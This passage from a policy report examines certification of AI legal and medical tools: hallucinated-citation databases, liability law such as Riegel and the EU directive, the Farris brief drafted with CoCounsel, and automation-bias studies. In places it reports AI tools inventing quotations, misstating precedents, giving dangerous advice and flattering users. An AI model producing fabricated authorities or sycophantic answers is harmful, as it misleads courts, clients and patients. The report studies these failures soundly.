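The collections overlap, so their totals can't be added together. Charlotin's had 712 decisions at the end of 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) and has grown since. But the number of new cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better AI models and tools.

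Part of that fall may disappear as late entries arrive. *Commit or Abstain?* reports that the database had 2,203 cases, 1,264 of them from 2026. That leaves 939 from earlier years, over 200 more than it held at the end of December 2025, so Charlotin must have found many of the older cases after that date. The counts for recent quarters will probably rise in the same way.

Tests of the models don't settle the matter either. Liu and colleagues put the share of false citations at 1.23% for the best version of GPT-4o and 6.57% for GPT-5.1. But GPT-5.1 dates from late 2025, so the tools people used in 2026 may well have been better.

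All these collections miss most kinds of harm. They include a case only if someone files a bad citation, someone else notices and the court writes about it. UNC Law Library also notes that readers see only the people who got caught. A tenant who moves out because a chatbot wrongly said there was no defence will never appear. Most errors involving real cases will also be missing, since they are harder to spot than invented cases.

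No one can calculate an error rate from the collections, because no one knows how many filings used AI. Charlotin told Robert that there aren't that many cases, "all things considered". That is reasonable for invented citations, since Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* reports 633,000 federal civil cases pending in 2025, but it is little evidence of how common bad advice is in general. The collections also don't show whether lawyers are more careful than other people. People representing themselves account for about 60% of Charlotin's US cases and 64% of Lee's entries, but Lee warns that such shares don't establish which group makes errors at a higher rate.

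The biggest gap for a certifier is the missing product names. Of the 50 newest entries in a May 2026 copy of Charlotin's database, only four named a tool. Three named legal products from LexisNexis or Thomson Reuters, and the fourth gave "Claude or ChatGPT". A regulator can't withdraw a certificate over an error it can't trace to a product. Courts could close this gap with little effort by ordering anyone who files an invented citation to name the tool and, if possible, the version.

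### Who should choose a lawyer's tools?

The government is a party to many court cases. It prosecutes people, deports them and refuses them benefits. If it also certified legal research tools, it could influence what its opponents find when they look for arguments against it, and what judges find when they check those arguments. The FDA, by contrast, usually has no stake in a patient's diagnosis.

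The danger exists even when officials act in good faith. Suppose they write the answer key for an immigration tool, and the courts haven't decided whether the government may detain a certain group of people without a bail hearing. If the officials believe it can, a tool would lose marks for giving a detainee's lawyer the opposite argument, even though providing that argument is part of its job.

A single approved tool would also weaken the checks within a trial, where each side is supposed to catch the other's mistakes. If the prosecutor, the defence lawyer and the judge's clerk all use the same product, they may all miss the same case. Errors can already pass from one side to the judge. Charlotin's database lists both the prosecutor and the judge as users of AI in a Georgia criminal case that involved invented and misrepresented authorities. The state's Supreme Court vacated the trial court's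 order in May 2026.

The usual reply is that courts or the bodies that regulate lawyers could certify AI tools. Bonardi and Branting would leave the decision to the body that regulates legal practice in each place, such as a bar association or the highest court. Courts already make rules on AI. California requires its courts to adopt policies on generative AI, and its State Bar has proposed requiring lawyers to verify their citations. Florida's Supreme Court amended its rules in May 2026 to require similar checks. But these rules govern people, and a court that can write them may still lack the staff to test software.

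These bodies are not always independent either. California's legislature created the State Bar in 1927 as an arm of the state's Supreme Court. Bar associations represent or regulate lawyers who could lose business to AI tools for the public. A court that had certified a tool might later have to hear a lawsuit about the tool's advice.

Splitting the work between a government laboratory and a court-appointed panel would reduce these conflicts. The laboratory could test data security and check whether citations exist, since those results don't depend on which side a lawyer represents. The panel could write the legal questions, with prosecutors and defence lawyers, or landlords' and tenants' lawyers, agreeing on the answers. Where they disagreed, the tool would have to present both views. Keeping the certificate optional would also help, because a lawyer who distrusted the panel could use an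 uncertified tool.

### What people would use instead

Low-income Americans get little or no legal help for 92% of their civil legal problems, according to a 2022 survey cited in *AI, UPL, & A2J* (Glesner Fines, 2025). They seek help for only about a quarter of those problems. A regulator that refuses to certify a flawed tool therefore can't assume that the tool's users will see a lawyer instead.

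The harm of going without help depends on the legal problem. A debtor who ignores a claim will usually lose by default, so even a mediocre tool may do some good if it gets them to respond on time. In immigration, doing nothing can be safer than doing the wrong thing. The lawyers who reviewed chatbot conversations for Escher and colleagues found suggestions that would make migrants more visible to officials seeking to deport them. A certifier could therefore reasonably tolerate more errors in a tool for debtors than in one for migrants.

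Refusing to certify specialised legal tools won't keep people from getting legal advice from AI, because many would turn to a general chatbot. Escher and colleagues built test conversations from 65 court cases on unauthorized practice of law and ran them on 23 models. By their automated count, 58.4% of the 26,910 responses gave advice that courts reserve for lawyers. The rate for Claude Fable 5 was 35.6 percentage points higher than for the older Claude Haiku 4.5. Between the two releases, Anthropic removed from its guidance an instruction to avoid giving legal advice, though the models differ in other ways too.

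That count includes all the advice the chatbots gave, good or bad. To judge its quality, four lawyers read ten conversations each. They found incomplete, misleading and sometimes dangerous advice, and complained mainly that the chatbots failed to ask for essential facts. The sample was small and came from high-stakes areas of law, and the lawyers did not compare the advice with what people manage on their own. Escher and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether chatbots leave people better off than no help.

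Court records give some indirect evidence. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) reports that between 2019 and 2025, federal cases not brought by prisoners rose by 62% where a party was self-represented and fell by 3% where both sides had lawyers. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) used writing style to identify complaints that AI had probably helped to draft. These complaints cited more law, but courts dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of other complaints by people without lawyers. Plaintiffs with apparently AI-assisted complaints won 6.4% of the cases that ended in a clear judgment, compared with 8.4% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

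These figures don't show that AI harmed anyone's case. People with weaker claims may be more likely to sue once drafting is easy, and writing style is an imperfect sign of AI use. The comparison also leaves out everyone who never filed. As Cohen-Sasson points out, if more people sue and the same share win, more people win in total.

A specialised tool would have to beat the general chatbot mainly at drawing out the facts. It can't give a tenant the right defence if the tenant doesn't mention the broken heating and the tool doesn't ask. In an experiment with 16 students, *LexPilot* (2026) had each participant read about a real Chinese civil case and then describe it from memory to a legal assistant. Law students included 86.6% of the key details, and the other students 68.1%.

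Existing tests mostly skip the step of selecting and ordering the facts. Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, argue that because experts have already done this for legal benchmarks, high scores show how well a model might serve a lawyer. When they added typing errors or irrelevant sentences about scenery to 100 exam questions, the accuracy of three small OpenAI models generally fell. Newer models may cope better with typing errors, but a certifier would still need to test them on messages from ordinary people that leave out important facts.

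The most useful evidence would come from a randomised trial. A court could offer some people the specialised tool, others a general chatbot and the rest its usual leaflets, then compare how many replied on time, raised a defence that applied to them and kept their homes. If the researchers also followed the people who gave up, they could detect harm that never appears in a court's decision.

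## Who answers for the errors of a certified tool?

Suppose a doctor prescribes ibuprofen on a certified tool's advice, and the patient's kidneys fail. The patient could sue the tool's maker, the doctor or the hospital. Depending on the country and the kind of approval, the certificate might bar the claim against the maker before a court examined the advice, or it might be only one piece of evidence. The certificate may also have contributed to the injury if it led the doctor to check the advice less carefully.

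### When federal approval blocks a lawsuit

Americans who sue over injuries usually rely on state law. But federal device law bars states from imposing safety requirements on a device that are "different from, or in addition to" federal ones. A jury's finding that a maker should have designed a safer device arguably creates such a requirement. The US Supreme Court has reached opposite results for the two main routes to market.

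The first case concerned Lora Lohr, whose pacemaker failed in 1990. She needed emergency surgery, and her doctor suspected a defect in the lead, the part that carries the signal to the heart. Medtronic had put the lead on sale through the 510(k) route and argued that federal law barred her claims. In *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996), the US Supreme Court let the claims proceed. The FDA had found the lead equivalent to older ones but had not required any particular design, so a jury could fault the design without contradicting the agency. Patients could already sue the makers of older devices, and Congress had created the route so that new devices could compete with those on the same terms. The Court also noted that the FDA spent an average of 20 hours on a 510(k) review, compared with 1,200 on a premarket approval.

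The second case concerned Charles Riegel. In 1996, a Medtronic balloon catheter burst inside his blocked artery during a procedure to widen it. This device had premarket approval. In *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008), the US Supreme Court ruled for the company, with one justice dissenting. The FDA had weighed the benefits and risks of this catheter, and Medtronic had to make it almost exactly as approved. A jury that demanded a safer but less effective catheter would therefore disrupt the federal decision. The majority added that a jury sees the patient a design injured but not the patients it helped.

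Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg replied in her dissent that Congress had passed the device law to protect patients, after failures such as the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive linked to several deaths. The law gives injured patients no federal compensation, so she found it hard to believe that Congress had meant to take away most state claims without saying so. Justice John Paul Stevens agreed with her about the history but thought the law's wording reached further than its purpose. Even under the majority's view, a state can let patients sue a maker for breaking the FDA's rules, because the state then adds nothing to the federal requirements.

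*Lohr* matters far more than *Riegel* for AI devices, because nearly all of them, including UpDoc, came through the 510(k) route. Their makers therefore generally lack the protection from state injury claims that *Riegel* provides. De Novo devices are a harder case, because a maker could argue that the special controls for its category are specific enough to block some claims.

Some defence arguments would extend the protection to cleared devices. vLex's *Can What The Supreme Court Said About Device Clearance In Lohr* argues that the 1996 decision dealt with a temporary process in which makers only had to notify the FDA, whereas the agency now decides whether each device may go on sale. The difference is real, but the Court repeated its 1996 description of the 510(k) route in *Riegel*, 18 years after Congress revised the law, though it did not have to decide the point in that case.

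*Riegel* also assumes that the device stays the same. If the maker of an approved AI device switched to a new language model without the required permission, it would break a federal rule, and a patient could sue on that basis. If the FDA had approved a predetermined change control plan, the maker could claim protection for every version released under it, including versions no FDA reviewer had seen. A court would then have to decide whether approving the plan was enough to protect those versions.

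The federal bar applies only to devices, so a company whose answer tool falls outside the definition avoids FDA review but cannot use this defence. A state that certified legal tools would have to decide whether a certificate protected the seller. *Riegel* gives little support for broad protection, because its reasoning depends on a thorough review of the product. A certificate based on 300 test questions would be a weak reason to deny an injured person compensation.

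### How the EU treats compliance

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) revises the EU's rules on defective products to cover software, and applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

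A maker that followed every safety rule can therefore still lose, while one that broke a rule is in a much worse position:

| What someone shows in court | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|
| The tool broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The court presumes a defect |
| The maker failed to disclose relevant evidence as required | The court presumes a defect |
| An obvious malfunction caused the harm during foreseeable use | The court presumes a defect |
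| Proof is excessively difficult, but a defect is likely | The court presumes a defect |
| A regulator recalled the tool | The court takes the recall into account but does not presume a defect |
| The tool met every safety rule | The court takes this into account, but the patient can still win |
| The defect resulted from obeying a legal requirement | The maker is not liable |

The maker can rebut any of these presumptions. But according to the preamble to the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), a patient does not have to explain how an AI system works to show that proof is excessively difficult. A patient with a plausible claim can also ask the court to order disclosure of evidence, with protection for trade secrets. Someone injured by a tool like Prof. Valmed might thus obtain test results that a hospital could not see before buying the tool.

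The maker cannot escape liability to the patient through its terms of use or by warning users to check every answer. Even if the doctor carelessly failed to check, the maker owes the patient full compensation, though national law may allow it to recover part of the money from the doctor. The supplier of a defective foundation model can also be liable.

Makers also remain responsible for their updates, and for failing to supply updates needed for safety. Products already on sale stay under the old rules, but Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a substantial modification or update may bring them under the new ones. Replacing the language model in an older tool could have that effect.

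The directive is less clear about wrong answers. Software counts as a product even if it runs in the cloud, but information does not. If a tool accurately repeated a wrong dose from a published guideline, its maker could argue that the information was at fault. If the guideline was right but the tool left out the kidney warning, the patient could more easily blame the software. Courts will have to settle the boundary between software and information.

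The directive does much less for users of legal tools, because it covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial losses. A debtor who lost a case after following a chatbot's advice would have to rely on other national laws. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, while a leading centre-right member, Arba Kokalari, argued that the AI Act was enough (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The AI Act sets duties for makers and users, but does not itself provide compensation for someone who loses a case.

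National laws will differ at first. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt the directive, and by late summer only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Germany keeps the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge of the time, but Finland will not let makers use it.

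### A brief drafted with CoCounsel

A lawyer answers to the court for what he or she files, whatever the seller of a tool owes. John Farris, who had pleaded guilty in a drug case, was appealing a finding that he had led others, which lengthened his recommended sentence. His court-appointed lawyer, Steven Howe, had a staff member upload case documents to Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel to produce a first draft. Howe then worked on the draft for six hours and filed it. The judges first became suspicious because the file was called "CoCounsel Skill Results".

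In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, found that the authorities cited in a brief were real but three quotations did not appear in them. The brief also said the court had reversed a similar finding in *United States v. Washington*, when the court had upheld it. It quoted *United States v. Anthony* as finding no evidence that the defendant had directed anyone, although that defendant had conceded doing so.

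Howe admitted that he had not properly verified the draft. The court held that lawyers' duties to check their citations "apply no matter the tools attorneys use", and that citing real cases did not excuse him. It added that lawyers must understand a tool's risks even if it comes from a trusted legal technology company, and cited the study by Magesh and colleagues. The judges removed Howe from the case, denied him payment for the appeal and referred him for possible discipline. He had practised for 40 years without being disciplined. Farris had to wait for a new lawyer to write new briefs.

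The judges did not discuss whether Thomson Reuters shared the blame. According to LLRX, Casetext, which created CoCounsel and which Thomson Reuters later bought, had advertised in 2023 that the tool "does not make up facts". No government had certified CoCounsel. A certificate might have persuaded the judges to be more lenient, but it probably would not have excused Howe, because the court based its decision on his own duty to check.

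If a certifier had required an automatic text search, the search would have caught all three false quotations, but someone had to read *Washington* to notice that the account of it was wrong. A user who opened the links would not discover a defence that the tool had left out, so it makes less sense to hold the user solely responsible for omissions.

### Do people check less when they trust a tool?

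Official approval appears to make patients trust medical AI more. Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 3,000 US adults about hypothetical tools. Respondents were more likely to trust and choose a tool with FDA approval or national certification. Patients interviewed for *Toward Patient-Centered AI Fact Labels* often felt reassured by regulatory approval but also wanted to know about the risks.

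Results for other labels are mixed. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) cites one study in which labels increased trust in AI and another that found no evidence of an increase. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) reviews an earlier study in which labels had no effect, perhaps because participants did not understand them.

An approval label might raise doctors' trust in a tool without making them check it much less. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a similar pattern for warnings, in an experiment with 2,610 people and an AI system that tended to flatter its users. Some participants saw one of three warnings and the rest saw none. The two stronger warnings reduced trust in the system's performance by about 0.11 standard deviations, a small effect, but had limited influence on whether people followed its advice.

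Experiments with health professionals measure behaviour more directly. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Mammograms rated correctly when the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
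|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Those first ten mammograms resemble a certificate, since they gave the radiologists a reason to trust the tool. But a tool that is wrong 12 times in 40 is much worse than a certifier should accept. The study can't show whether radiologists would be more alert or less alert to errors that occurred once in 500 scans.

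*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals with similar results. Correct AI advice made accurate diagnoses much more likely, but wrong advice made participants less accurate than they were without it. The review also reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to check, and that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. Citations make an answer easier to check, but they may also reassure a reader who never opens them.

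Other trials are more encouraging. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of responses from a model called AMIE. Doctors working with the model identified most hallucinations and made fewer errors overall. The true rate of hallucinations may be higher, because the cardiologists could report only the ones they noticed.

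Doctors can also trust a good tool too little. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Physicians with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, and those without it 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Many of the physicians with access must have failed to use what the model offered, so a certificate that made them take a good tool more seriously might help their patients.

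*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that a model's suggestions helped less experienced physicians diagnose rare blood diseases but did not help specialists. Biased suggestions greatly reduced the gains. The people who benefit most from a tool may therefore be the least able to notice its mistakes.

None of these experiments compared how many errors professionals missed when using the same tool with and without a government certificate. A certifier could run that comparison by planting ten errors in a set of the tool's answers, telling a random half of the participants that the tool was certified, and counting the errors each group caught.

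### Is a false sense of security worse than no certificate?

A certified tool can make fewer errors and still lead to more harm. Suppose an uncertified tool gives 10 wrong answers in 100, and suspicious lawyers catch eight of them, so two get through. A certified tool gives only four wrong answers in 100, but its users relax and catch only 40% of them, so 2.4 get through on average. The certified tool would be safer only if its users caught more than half of its errors.

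This danger is behind Fraser MacLean's objection to the British Columbia proposal. Ari Wormeli, one of the proposal's sponsors, rejected the idea that a list of approved tools would discourage lawyers from learning the tools' limits. He told Mach that lawyers would still be accountable for misusing the tools but should not have to "look at the source code".

Wormeli has the stronger argument on matters that a lawyer cannot judge alone. A lawyer with one account and a few hours can't find out what a supplier does with confidential questions, or whether a tool gets 1% or 5% of its answers wrong. MacLean himself accepted that a list of tools that met basic standards for confidentiality, privacy and security would help. Lawyers who use a listed tool would still need to read the cases they cite.

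His objection is more persuasive against a general mark of approval for accuracy. A certifier can test a sample of answers, but only the user sees the answer about a particular client or patient. A label could give the measured error rate and the checks the user still needs to make, for example: "In tests, 3 of 100 answers contained a serious error. Open every cited case." Since the warning experiment suggests that wording alone may have little effect, the certifier should also require that the tool make checking quick, perhaps by showing the source passage beside each claim.

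### Use beyond the certified purpose

A tool can also cause harm when someone uses it for a purpose nobody tested. Riegel's doctor used the catheter in a heavily calcified artery, against the label's warning, and inflated it to ten atmospheres, above the stated limit of eight. The FDA had judged the catheter's safety under the conditions on its label, so its approval was poor evidence of how the catheter would perform in that artery, though it still protected Medtronic from the lawsuit.

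A pharmacist who asks a tool certified for adults about a child's dose has ignored the tool's limits, but the maker could have foreseen the question and designed the tool to refuse it. Under the new EU rules, a court must consider reasonably foreseeable use, which includes some misuse, so a narrow statement of purpose will not always protect the maker.

A hospital that changes a tool can take on the maker's responsibility. For example, a hospital might rewrite the instructions of a pharmacists' tool so that parents can use it. If this is a substantial modification outside the maker's control, EU law can treat the hospital as the manufacturer of the modified product. The hospital would then answer for defects in the part it changed, although it may know far less than the original maker about how the model behaves.

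To reduce such misuse, a certifier should test the tool with questions that only hint at a use outside its approved purpose. For example, if a pharmacist enters a weight of 20 kilograms and no age, a tool certified for adults should ask the patient's age before giving a dose.
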